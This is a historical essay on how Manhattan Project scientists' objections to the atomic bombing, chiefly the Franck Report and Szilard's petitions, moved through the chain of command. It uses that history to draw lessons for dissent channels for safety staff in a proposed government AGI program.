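# Scientists' dissent inside the Manhattan Project and what it shows for safety staff in AGI programs

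## The bomb project, who made the decisions, and what it means to be heard

The Manhattan Project, the secret US Army program that built the first atomic bombs, ran from 1942 to 1946 under General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer. In June and July 1945 some of its scientists, most of them at the University of Chicago, objected in writing to dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. A committee led by the physicist James Franck wrote the Franck Report, and another physicist, Leo Szilard, followed it with a petition. The bombing went ahead in August. Nine years later the project's best-known scientist, J. Robert Oppenheimer, lost his security clearance after a hearing. These events bear on whether researchers inside a secret crash program can warn of a catastrophe and be heard, and whether the answer would hold for a government program to build artificial general intelligence.

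Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. The comparison with the bomb project comes partly from Washington. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China, made it in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first key recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined more strictly, as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It recommended giving leading AI, cloud and data-center companies multiyear contracts and money, and giving the supplies they need a top defense-priority rating. Both steps are about speed, and neither gives an engineer who thinks the system is dangerous a place to raise that concern.

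In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) expects the technical teams who handle the models to be the first to learn of a new danger. Some of those people would be safety staff, meaning employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the AI systems their organization builds. She proposes a dissent channel that must resolve concerns, not just log them, with a stand-in who speaks for the objector so that the objector can stay anonymous. The Chicago scientists, physicists and chemists who had come to make plutonium, had no such channel, and objecting was not their job.

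### The sites and the chain of command

In early 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to bring all work on "piles", the first nuclear reactors, together in Chicago, which led to the Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab (Nagamiya, 2026, *The Atomic Bomb*). The lab had to prove that a chain reaction would work and show how to make plutonium, one of the two bomb materials. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated the other, uranium-235, and from August 1943 also housed the headquarters of the Manhattan Engineer District, the Army organization that ran the project. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium in quantity. Oppenheimer directed the design and assembly of the bombs at Los Alamos, on a guarded mesa in New Mexico.

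Scientists dominated the effort at the start. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history by the Energy Department's chief historian, they moved into a supporting role in the middle of 1942, when the Army Corps of Engineers took over construction. Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, tried to preserve some of their influence. With authority from Secretary of War Henry Stimson, he set up a Military Policy Committee with one representative each from the Army, the Navy and his own office, which he hoped would bring scientists closer to the decisions.

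By the spring of 1945 an objection from a Chicago scientist had to climb through five people:

1. Arthur Compton, director of the Met Lab
2. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the district engineer at Oak Ridge
3. General Groves, in Washington
4. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War
5. Harry Truman, president since 12 April 1945

Besides commanding the project, Groves helped lead the group that picked target cities, and he wrote the order of 25 July to attack. A protest against bombing a city therefore had to pass through an officer who was helping to choose the cities. Stimson could overrule Groves, and did so on one point when he removed Kyoto, Japan's old capital, from the list. So it mattered a good deal whether a paper stopped with Groves or reached Stimson.

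Alongside this hierarchy, Stimson formed the Interim Committee in early May 1945, with Truman's approval, to recommend how to use the bomb in the war and what atomic policy to adopt afterward, according to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*. It met eight times, starting on 9 May, according to the Nuclear Museum. According to *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002), the committee's name reflected the fact that Stimson set it up without Congress's knowledge. Its members included Bush, the Harvard president James Conant, Arthur Compton's brother Karl, and James Byrnes, whom Truman had picked as his next Secretary of State. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised the committee as its Scientific Panel.

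Gosling calls the Panel the connection between the scientists and the policy makers. It was a shorter route than the Army's because it skipped both Nichols and Groves. But Compton sat on the Panel and also ran the Met Lab, so a Chicago scientist who followed the rules would start with him on either route.

### Compartmentalization

Compartmentalization is the rule that each worker learns only what his or her own task requires. Under the District's wording, given in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a person had to need a piece of classified information to do the job, and could then have only as much as was "necessary for him to execute his function." Employees were to work in small teams and not inspect or discuss the work of others. The Army also applied the principle well outside the laboratories. It had plant blueprints split up so that no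 one reader could see the whole, and it told plant managers to divide their raw material orders among several suppliers. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other. The agreement specified who could talk and how, and it put three subjects off limits: production piles, military weapons, and the time schedules of the various developments. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago. Someone in Chicago who worried about how the Army would use the bomb needed to know roughly what the weapon was and when it would be ready, but officially Los Alamos could not tell him either.

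Scientists could talk more freely within Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium. Groves complained that it covered too much of the project, and according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, the two men compromised by admitting scientists and keeping technicians out. Groves still barred talk of production schedules and of engineering details at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge, although Los Alamos needed both.

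The project had real spies to keep out. A Soviet agent in Chicago had obtained considerable technical information through Met Lab employees by the time the FBI discovered him in April 1944, and two scientists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union without knowing of each other. Critics of the policy mostly objected that it slowed the work. Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that it had delayed the production of uranium-235 by eighteen months, though this was his own estimate. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, comparing the job to one done with "three hands tied behind your back".

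People in the same laboratory could not easily find out that they shared a worry. John Simpson, then a young physicist at the Met Lab, later recalled that he had no idea Franck and Szilard were already working on the same questions he was. Byers adds that the younger scientists held seminars despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes.

Gosling counts it as a great advantage for Groves that he could make decisions with little regard for ordinary peacetime politics. But secrecy also meant that no newspaper and hardly any legislator could object, which left only the project's insiders to do so. Aftergood (2014), in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, describes the project as a template for later secret government programs.

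### From 1942 to Nagasaki

The dates below come from Gosling, except for that of the Franck Report, which is from Byers.

- **13 August 1942:** The Army establishes the Manhattan Engineer District. Groves takes command of the project on 17 September.
- **2 December 1942:** Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction.
- **28 December 1942:** President Roosevelt approves full-scale production plants.
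- **April 1943:** Bomb design begins at Los Alamos.
- **12 April 1945:** Roosevelt dies. Stimson and Groves brief Truman on the bomb on 25 April.
- **7 May 1945:** Germany surrenders.
- **31 May and 1 June 1945:** The Interim Committee meets and favors using the bomb on Japan without warning. Stimson tells Truman so on 6 June.
- **11 June 1945:** Date of the Franck Report.
- **21 June 1945:** The Interim Committee, following its Scientific Panel, confirms its advice.
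- **16 July 1945:** The Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, succeeds in New Mexico.
- **25 July 1945:** The Army Air Force receives the order to attack.
- **6 August 1945:** A uranium bomb destroys Hiroshima.
- **9 August 1945:** A plutonium bomb destroys much of Nagasaki.

Germany's surrender removed the reason many of the scientists had joined, and Hiroshima followed thirteen weeks later. Those weeks felt very different in Chicago and in New Mexico. The Met Lab in Chicago had largely solved its main problems by 1944. In *The Franck Report* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), the arms-control writer Michael Krepon notes that once the focus of the project moved elsewhere, the Chicago scientists had the time and distance for second thoughts. The contrast was already clear in July 1944, when, according to Gosling's chronology, Met Lab scientists issued a "Prospectus on Nucleonics" on the international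 control of atomic energy. That same month, Los Alamos gave up on its gun design for a plutonium bomb and reorganized around implosion, a much harder method. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, told the BBC near the end of his life that in the race against the clock he forgot to think about why he had joined.

What I would take from this is rendered more interesting by the rules on talking, because they cut the other way.

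Scientists could talk more freely inside Los Alamos than inside the Chicago laboratory, yet most of the written dissent came from Chicago, and few people at Los Alamos questioned the work once Germany's defeat was in sight. Having time to think seems to have mattered more than being allowed to talk, but the laboratories also differed in other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence.

### Three kinds of concern

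People inside such a program can fear different things. The first is an accident, in which the device does harm that nobody intended. In late 1942 the project's scientific committee discovered that Compton was building the experimental pile under a stadium grandstand in the middle of Chicago. He had chosen the site without telling the committee or Groves. Groves and a group of scientists took several days to satisfy themselves that the danger was small.

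Misuse is the fear that the device will work and the people who control it will use it wrongly, such as by bombing a city without warning. The third fear is of a race, in which other countries respond by building the same thing. Szilard described this danger in a March 1945 memorandum, in which he imagined an enemy smuggling bombs across the long US coastline into American cities and setting them off later.

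The three concerns called for different kinds of knowledge. Scientists were the experts on accidents, and the commander had his own reasons to listen, since an explosion in Chicago would have wrecked his project. If they raised misuse, he could reply that targets were a matter for soldiers and statesmen. An arms race fell in between, because physicists could estimate how soon another country might build a bomb but had no special insight into what Stalin would do. Bush and Conant, near the top of the project, shared the dissenters' worry about a race, and by September 1944 they were urging international agreements to prevent one. The Franck Report connected misuse to the race, arguing that a surprise attack would make a race harder to stop.

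Hastings-Woodhouse divides the risks of advanced AI in nearly the same way, except that loss of control over powerful systems takes the place of the accident. The other two risks are misuse and upsets to the international balance of power that could lead to military escalation.

### The five steps of being heard

"They were ignored" and "they were heard and overruled" are both common verdicts on the Chicago scientists, and each covers several different things that could have happened. It is more useful to ask how far a concern got. It is heard to the extent that it passes five steps:

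1. **Submitted.** The objector puts the concern to a superior or an official body, and does not only share it with colleagues.
2. **Delivered.** It reaches someone who can decide the matter. Timing counts here. Byers reports that historians believe Truman settled on using the bomb in a talk with Byrnes on 1 June, ten days before the date of the Franck Report.
3. **Reported accurately.** Whoever carries or summarizes the concern passes on what the objector actually argued.
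4. **Answered on its merits.** Someone with authority gives reasons that meet the argument, whether or not they accept it.
5. **Acted on.** The plan changes because of it.

A concern that passes the first four steps but fails at the fifth has had a fair hearing, and the objector may have been wrong. Failure at the second or third step is the organization's fault even if the objector was wrong, because the person deciding never had the chance to judge the objection. The fifth step is the hardest to confirm, because a plan can change for reasons unrelated to the objection.

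### What wartime documents can show

Most of these steps leave written records, which are better evidence than what people remembered afterwards. A dated memorandum records what someone asked for before anyone knew the outcome. For example, Szilard said in a 1960 interview that he did not think a demonstration had been the real issue, but the Franck Report, which he helped to write, had recommended one in an uninhabited area. He may have been right about what mattered most, but the interview alone would give a poor idea of what the committee proposed to the government.

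Documents can also record who received a paper and who attended a meeting. The surviving copy of the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) is stamped top secret and marked as copy 1 of 12. The Interim Committee's notes (1945) on its 19 July meeting list Groves as present by invitation but don't list any member of the Scientific Panel.

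Wartime records also sometimes correct the familiar story of a race against Hitler, which is how many participants remembered the project. In May 1943, according to minutes Byers quotes, the Military Policy Committee was already discussing a Japanese fleet as the best first target, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. On 27 March 1945, six weeks before Germany surrendered, Groves wrote up a talk with the Under Secretary of War, who had asked whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves had heard no rumors of it. The two agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but would not remove "the necessity for going ahead".

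The written record has gaps, some of them deliberate. Groves explained in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 6* that he wrote very little down during the war because paper was a security hazard. According to Gosling, the Interim Committee discussed a demonstration over lunch on 31 May. When the files contain no reply to an objection, nobody may have replied, or someone may have replied aloud.

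## The Franck Report: its argument and its reception

On 2 June 1945 Arthur Compton briefed the Met Lab staff on the Interim Committee's conclusions, which prompted a burst of activity in Chicago, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. James Franck, a German refugee with a Nobel Prize in physics, chaired a committee of seven on the bomb's political and social problems. Its members included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, who had developed the chemistry for extracting plutonium. Eugene Rabinowitch, another émigré, wrote the text in about a week. He later credited Franck and Szilard with the report's emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan.

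Most of the Franck Report's sixteen typed pages concern the years after the war. The use of the bomb against Japan takes up only part of the third of its five sections and some of the closing summary. In the preamble, the seven men disclaimed any authority on national policy but felt obliged to write as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind knew nothing about.

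### Why only an agreement could protect the country

The committee thought secrecy would delay other countries by a few years at most. British scientists already knew almost everything except some engineering processes. Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940 and had the experience to retrace the American steps. Secrets would be harder to keep in peacetime, because the project's own scientists would disperse to universities and continue related research. Senior officials had already accepted this much. On 25 April, Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, had told Truman it was "practically certain" that the United States could not remain the only country able to build the bomb.

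Cornering the world's uranium would not work either. Friendly countries controlled the largest known deposits, but the old mines in Czechoslovakia lay outside the Western group, and the Soviet Union was already mining radium, which comes from uranium ore. The committee thought it unlikely that a country with a fifth of the world's land had no large deposits. This contradicted General Groves's view, whether or not the members knew it. The historian Wellerstein (2012) explains in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that Groves was secretly trying to control supplies of thorium, a metal that a reactor can turn into bomb material, and that he considered control of ores, more than secrecy, the key to an American monopoly.

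The remaining hope was to stay ahead by building more and bigger bombs than anyone else. American industry could certainly do that, but the committee did not think a larger stockpile would prevent a surprise attack. An enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, perhaps by hiding bombs in American cities and setting them off together. The committee estimated that a country with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles. Destroying a hundred well-chosen blocks of five square miles each would cripple the United States, so the only defense was to scatter industry and people until no 500 square miles were worth attacking. The committee knew this was drastic and included it to show what the country would face without an international agreement.

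The weakest step in the argument is the committee's doubt that retaliation would deter anyone, which rested partly on the difficulty American bombers would have in hitting a country whose industry was spread out. The committee did not foresee missiles on submarines, which an attacker cannot reliably destroy first. The United States never dispersed its cities, and no surprise nuclear attack has come, though people still dispute how much of that is due to deterrence and how much to luck.

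The committee was hopeful about an agreement because every great power had reason to fear the alternative. Even the Soviet Union, despite its size, would fear losing Moscow and Leningrad. The obstacle was a lack of trust, so the committee suggested controls that did not depend on signatures alone. Inspectors living at the mines could ration uranium ore, but this would prevent nuclear power as well as bombs. Or countries could produce as much uranium as they liked while inspectors kept account of every pound. Any attempt to obstruct the inspectors would violate the treaty.

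### With an agreement in reach, and without one

The Franck Report argued that an international agreement on nuclear weapons depended on trust, so how the world first learned of the bomb mattered a great deal. The committee assessed the options for revealing it twice, once for readers who thought an agreement possible and once for those who did not.

The Franck Report argued that if an international agreement on nuclear weapons was possible, a surprise attack on Japan would make it harder to reach. The attack would shock the Soviet Union, neutral countries and even allies, who would hardly trust a country that had secretly prepared such a weapon and then proposed to abolish it. The committee conceded that the attack might save American lives, but thought the loss of trust might outweigh that. It also doubted that the first bombs, which it expected to be small and inefficient, could break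 Japan's will when ordinary bombing had already burned most of its major cities.

The committee preferred a demonstration "on the desert or a barren island" in front of representatives of the United Nations, which in June 1945 still meant the alliance fighting the Axis. The United States could then say that it had held back a terrible weapon and would give the weapon up if other countries joined in supervising it.

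The committee would still accept bombing Japan after the demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved. Other nations would then share the responsibility. An ultimatum might come first, telling Japan to surrender or at least to evacuate a certain region.

The committee argued that if an agreement was unlikely, the United States had reason to wait before using the bomb. Revealing the weapon in any form, even in a harmless demonstration, would start an unlimited arms race, which the United States should want to delay as long as possible. It had spent about three years reaching the first stage of production. A second stage, which would turn thorium and common uranium into bomb material, could supply a large stockpile in another five or six years. Until then, it was better to leave other countries unsure whether the bomb worked.

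The report's closing summary partly retracts this. If Congress and the public would not pay for further work on a weapon they had never seen, delay might be a mistake, because leaks could prompt other countries to start racing while the American program lacked money. Secret development could also make other countries more suspicious.

The Franck Report recommended a demonstration under one assumption and advised against it under the other, but the committee did not estimate which assumption was more likely. Its only unconditional recommendation on using the bomb was that the United States should not attack Japan early and without warning. The committee also urged that the country's highest political leaders make the decision as a matter of long-range policy.

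The report's reasoning also rests less on morality than its reputation suggests. The historian Kirstein, in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, calls the arguments for a demonstration tactical and not ethical, which is mostly right. The committee made the case for delay "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations", and where it wrote of horror at the bomb, it meant chiefly other people's horror and the harm it would do to the United States. Its comparison with poison gas, which the Army had in quantity and did not use, shows some moral feeling, but even there the committee argued from opinion polls.

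### How the forecasts held up

The committee gave dates and quantities, so readers can compare its forecasts with what happened. The warhead counts in the right-hand column are rounded published estimates.

| Forecast of June 1945 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Others overcome the American head start three or four years after the first revelation | The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima |
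| Others draw even in eight to ten years | In 1955 the Soviet Union had about 200 warheads and the United States more than 2,000. The Soviet total passed the American one only in the late 1970s |
| Within ten years other countries may have the bomb | The Soviet Union had it in 1949, Britain in 1952 |
| In ten years, a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT | The Trinity test reached about that five weeks later |
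| A substantial stockpile in five or six years, through the second stage of production | The United States had about 300 bombs in 1950, without that second stage |

The first forecast was very good, although the committee expected Soviet physicists to work the problem out for themselves. In fact, Fuchs and Hall had passed them the American design, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Without spies, the forecast might have been a year or more too early. It was also not unusual. According to Gosling, the Interim Committee left a meeting with industrialists on 1 June believing that the United States had a lead of three to ten years over the Soviet Union.

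The Soviet Union nearly caught up with American bomb technology on the Franck Report's schedule. It exploded a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the United States. It still had far fewer bombs, but the report had also argued that numbers would matter less than people thought, since a few dozen bombs on the right cities would be enough.

The committee's error about explosive power mattered more at the time. On 23 April, seven weeks before the report, Groves (1945) estimated in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT "now", and possibly 100,000 eventually. Franck's committee in Chicago did not expect a 20,000-ton bomb until about 1955. Because Los Alamos could not discuss weapons with Chicago, the committee told the government that the first bombs might be too weak to affect Japan. Anyone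 with Groves's figures could see that the committee was working from poor information.

The case for delay is harder to test because nobody tried it. It assumed that other governments would be guessing, but Stalin's spies had told him a good deal. Still, he made the Soviet project a crash program only in August 1945, after Hiroshima, which is roughly the effect the committee had predicted an American revelation would have.

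### From Chicago to the Interim Committee

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June and tried to see Stimson. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, and Franck had to leave the report with an assistant. Compton addressed his cover letter of the same date to Stimson, for the attention of George Harrison, a consultant who chaired the Interim Committee when Stimson was away.

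The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, notes that Compton had doubts about the report but urged Stimson to study it. In his letter, Compton complained that Franck's committee had left out "the probable net saving of many lives". This was unfair, because the committee had mentioned the saving of American lives and argued that other harms might outweigh it, although it never tried to estimate how many lives were at stake. Compton also thought that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one. The report's failure to address this point was a real gap.

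Kirstein also charges that Compton described the report as a call to outlaw any use of the bomb in war and left out the conditions under which the committee would accept an attack. The omission made the committee look more firmly opposed to using the bomb than it was. It mattered less than it would have if Compton had sent only a summary, because he enclosed the whole text and a reader with half an hour could check his account against it.

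The report then went to the Scientific Panel. Compton appears to have carried copies to the other three members at Los Alamos on 14 June, two days before they approved a reply. Oppenheimer signed the reply for all four, and it fills less than two pages. The panel said that the first use of the bomb should improve international relations and help save American lives in the war with Japan. To improve relations, it recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China, as well as Britain, about the weapon before using it, and asking how they might cooperate.

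The four men reported that their colleagues disagreed about using the bomb. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would weaken the American position in later talks. Others stressed the chance to save lives at once and thought military use would help international relations, because they cared more about preventing war in general than about getting rid of one weapon. The Panel sided with the second group. It could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

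This was a short but fair summary of the optimistic half of the Franck Report. The Panel did not mention the other half, the argument that even a demonstration might come too soon. It also judged the demonstration by whether it would end the war, although Franck's committee had proposed it for a different purpose.

After advising the government to go ahead, the Panel's four members ended their reply by saying that, as scientists, they had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. The Franck committee had opened with much the same admission, but then explained why it felt a duty to speak. An official could take the Panel's technical finding as expert advice and treat the scientists' political worries as outside their field, even though the recommendation also rested on a political judgment. After the bombings, however, Compton,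 Lawrence and colleagues used their *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* to offer Stimson their opinions on the future of national security.

On 21 June the Interim Committee followed the Panel and reaffirmed that the Army should use the bomb at the earliest opportunity, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings. It also recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the weapon at the coming conference of Allied leaders. The National Security Archive also describes a third, less noticed decision that day. The committee advised revoking the clause of the August 1943 Quebec Agreement in which the United States and Britain had promised not to use the bomb on anyone else without each other's consent. This would have ended Britain's share in the decision, when Franck's group had wanted more nations to have one.

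Harrison wrote to Stimson about the Chicago objections on 26 June, five days after that meeting. He summarized the main arguments but described the scientists as opposing use of the bomb "against any enemy country at this time". Kirstein calls this inaccurate because it leaves out the report's conditions. The phrase "at this time" reflects part of the report's case for delay, but someone who read only that line would not learn that Franck's committee had described conditions under which the United States could end up bombing Japan.

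That same day, Stimson read out a draft memorandum to the president on a warning to Japan, according to the minutes of the Committee of Three (1945), a regular meeting of the heads of the War, Navy and State departments. The warning the Allies issued from Potsdam on 26 July threatened "prompt and utter destruction" but did not mention a new weapon.

### Could a demonstration have worked?

In 1945, "demonstration" could mean an explosion at an uninhabited site, but "military demonstration" was often a euphemism for bombing a city. Ernest Lawrence had raised the idea of a demonstration to persuade the Japanese at the Interim Committee's lunch on 31 May, and Gosling lists the others' objections: the bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or put American prisoners in the area, and a later attack would have lost its shock value. A dud or a downed plane was a more serious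 risk because the Army would have only two bombs in early August and a third later that month.

A demonstration might have failed to impress anyone even if the bomb had worked. In *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016), the physicist Frank von Hippel, Franck's grandson, and the journalist Fumihiko Yoshida describe how a night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have looked. It would have reached its brightest after about a second and a half and faded to a tenth of that by eight seconds. Few officials would have happened to be watching, and those looking straight at it might have gone blind. Nothing would have remained the next morning to show what the bomb could do to a city.

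Japan's response to Hiroshima strengthens this objection. Army leaders received accurate reports of the damage, but they played it down and reportedly told the cabinet that the bomb might have been conventional. If officials could argue about the destruction of a city, they could have argued for much longer about a demonstration explosion over water.

The Franck Report also set no timetable for the demonstration it proposed or for the approvals that were to follow. Consulting the Allies and American public opinion could easily have taken months, while people were dying every day in the Pacific, in China and under the conventional bombing of Japan. An announcement would have given Japan time to prepare its air defenses. If the demonstration had then failed to bring surrender, the United States would have faced the same decision again with fewer bombs and a better-prepared enemy.

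The opponents, too, had a long-term argument. Compton believed that the world needed to see what the weapon did, and this has some merit. Von Hippel and Yoshida, who are sympathetic to the report, concede that the taboo on nuclear weapons might have been weaker without the sight of the two bombed cities. They also doubt that any offer of international control would have restrained someone as suspicious as Stalin.

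These objections make a strong case against trying to end the war with a harmless explosion over Japan, but a much weaker one against what Franck's committee proposed. Nobody could have shot down the plane or moved prisoners to the site if the explosion had taken place in an American desert in front of Allied observers. The Army was about to set off a bomb in the New Mexico desert anyway, so inviting observers would not have used up a weapon, although a dud would have been embarrassing. The Chicago scientists wanted to influence the governments that would have to sign an agreement. Von Hippel and Yoshida point out that the Panel changed the audience to the government of Japan.

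The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about priorities. The Panel gave more weight to ending the war soon, while Franck's committee was prepared to let the war last longer for a better chance of controlling the weapon afterwards. Neither tried to estimate how much better that chance would be, and with Stalin involved the improvement may have been small.

Later research has not settled the matter. von Hippel and Yoshida think that a bomb dropped on the forested mountains within 50 kilometers of Tokyo might have affected Japan's leaders as much as the destruction of two distant cities. They also lean toward some historians' view that the Soviet attack in Manchuria did more than either bomb to bring about the surrender. If that view is right, the bombings achieved less than the Panel expected, but this is no reason to think that a burned forest would have achieved more.

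### What the Army cut in 1946

The public first read the report in a version the Army had edited. In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked permission to publish it as part of the Chicago scientists' campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. The Army replied in February with eight changes, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch had helped found, printed the edited version in May.

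Some of the cuts had a plausible security purpose. The censor removed references to thorium, which Groves was still trying to buy up. He also changed "million" to "thousand" in a phrase that called the bomb "a million times more destructive" than a German rocket. A rocket carried about a ton of explosive, so the right figure for the bombs of 1945 was about 15,000 to 20,000. A million would fit a hydrogen bomb, and Wellerstein thinks this is probably why the censor objected. Von Hippel and Yoshida still quoted "thousand" in the *Bulletin* seventy years later.

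Other cuts were plainly political. The Army removed the sentence on the "fateful importance" of how the world first learned of the bomb, another on how a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an agreement, and the closing plea to treat the decision as national policy. Franck's committee had also written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", and the censor reworded this to refer to tactics instead of tacticians.

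One sentence of the Franck Report was missing from every published version for decades. It followed the passage explaining that the scientists had built the bomb out of fear of Germany. In 2014 Wellerstein found an original copy in the National Archives on which someone had typed x's over the sentence and then inked it out. He could make out a warning that early unannounced use of the bomb "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany". He is unsure of "nascent", but the word has an "n" in it, is about that long and seems to end in "ent". He thinks the sentence had no bearing on security.

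The printed version also lacks the passage on the second stage of production, which contained the figures behind the case for delay. The Army's list included only the word "thorium" from that passage, and Wellerstein does not know who cut the passage. Readers in 1946 therefore got a weaker version of the committee's practical argument than the officials of June 1945, who had the full text.

### The report on the five steps

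1. **Submitted: yes.** Compton sent it to the Secretary of War the day after its date, and Franck went to Washington in person.
2. **Delivered: in part, and late.** Harrison received it, but historians are not sure that Stimson ever read it, and there is no sign that Truman did. Stimson (1947), in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, wrote that he had been directly connected with all major decisions on atomic policy, which makes the doubt about him serious. If Truman had made up his mind on 1 June, even instant delivery would have been too late.
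3. **Reported accurately: in part.** The full text traveled with Compton's letter. The summaries left out the conditions for using the bomb, the intended audience for the demonstration and the argument for delay.
4. **Answered on its merits: in part.** The Panel gave reasons for rejecting a demonstration, although it answered a different proposal from the one in the report. Nobody answered the argument for delay. Nor did any reply get back to Chicago, where Rabinowitch felt surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".
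5. **Acted on: no.** The Army attacked without a demonstration or a specific warning. Truman did mention a powerful new weapon to Stalin at Potsdam, without saying that it was atomic, but the Panel and the Interim Committee had both recommended telling him, so the Franck Report can claim little credit for it. By then Szilard had already turned to a petition.

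## The petitions and the poll of July 1945

Szilard no longer believed that anyone could dissuade the government from bombing Japanese cities. Phone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos had suddenly stopped, and he inferred that a test was near. He wanted a petition so that the scientists would go on record against the bombing on moral grounds, according to a later account of his quoted in Howard Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Gest was a young chemist at Oak Ridge that summer and signed a petition himself.

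In two weeks Szilard wrote two versions of a petition to Truman. Scientists at Oak Ridge wrote three papers, one of which attacked Szilard's petition, and Arthur Compton arranged a poll in Chicago.

### The argument about silence

Szilard sent the first version to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a letter saying that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations" (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). He admitted that Truman would probably decide on grounds of expediency, but he wrote that there were such arguments on both sides, and that nobody could weigh them in a short petition without a full analysis of the country's position after the war.

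Szilard noted that many of the scientists blamed individual Germans for failing to protest against their country's crimes. The Germans' excuse was that protest would have achieved nothing, and Szilard found this hard to accept even though protesters there had risked their lives. He argued that scientists in Chicago had less excuse, because they risked only the displeasure of the people running the project. He added that the public could not object because it did not know the bomb existed, so only those who had worked on it, a "sample of the population", could form an opinion.

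Szilard's argument is a good reply to anyone who says that physicists have no special understanding of politics, because he did not claim that they had any. He thought the scientists had a duty to speak because they knew about the bomb and other citizens did not. Calling them a sample of Americans was a stretch, though, since a few hundred researchers at a university laboratory were hardly typical. His reasoning also set a low standard for the petition, which could succeed by putting the scientists' views on record even if it persuaded nobody.

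Szilard also had a practical case ready. In undated drafts of a letter to the Secretary of War, now among his papers at the University of California, San Diego, he predicted that within ten years other countries might have bombs weighing less than a ton, each able to destroy ten to twenty square miles of a city, and that bombing Japan would start an arms race with Russia. But people who shared these fears disagreed about when to show the world the bomb, and members of the Franck committee had also disagreed about this. Some wanted to wait until an agreement with Russia looked more likely, while others thought waiting would breed distrust, but both groups could sign a petition that made a moral case.

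### From the 3 July version to the 17 July version

*Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945) is the 3 July version, which Szilard never submitted. He rewrote it to win more support, and the final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. Both have eight paragraphs and open with the same words, in which Szilard tells Truman that he faces the "fateful decision" whether to allow the use of atomic bombs. Szilard then writes in both that the danger of an atomic attack on the United States has passed, but he gives Germany's defeat as the reason only in the final version, and the two texts differ from that point on.

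| Subject | 3 July | 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Destroying Japanese cities with atomic bombs may be effective | "Attacks by atomic bombs" may be effective |
| When an attack would be wrong | In the present phase of the war, at least unless the United States announces its terms and Japan has a chance to surrender | Unless the United States publishes its terms in detail and Japan has a chance to surrender |
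| If Japan refuses | The United States might need to re-examine its position | The United States might, in certain circumstances, find itself forced to use the bomb, but should first consider its moral responsibilities |
| Bombing of cities | Atomic bombs are for the "ruthless annihilation of cities", and American planes already use methods that Americans condemned when Germany bombed England | No mention |
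| The future | The country that sets the precedent may open an era of devastation | The same, with a warning that rival powers could annihilate American cities, and that America's lead obliges it to show restraint |
| Request to Truman | Rule out the bomb in the present phase of the war | Rule out the bomb unless Japan has refused detailed public terms, and even then decide in light of the moral responsibilities |

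The last row matters most. On 3 July Szilard stated his condition in the third paragraph but left it out of the closing request, so a hasty reader could think he was asking for an unconditional ban. On 17 July he put the condition in the request itself and made it slightly stricter by asking for terms "in detail".

He also dropped the only passage that accused the Army of something it was already doing. He did this for tactical reasons, not because he had changed his mind. A draft of 13 August in his papers, addressed to Truman, returns to the comparison with German bombing and calls further attacks on Japanese civilians a flagrant violation of American moral standards.

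Szilard told Compton on 19 July that the final version dealt only with the moral issue, but he had brought back some of his practical argument in the new paragraphs about rival powers. Their warning that American cities could be annihilated appeals to self-interest as much as to conscience.

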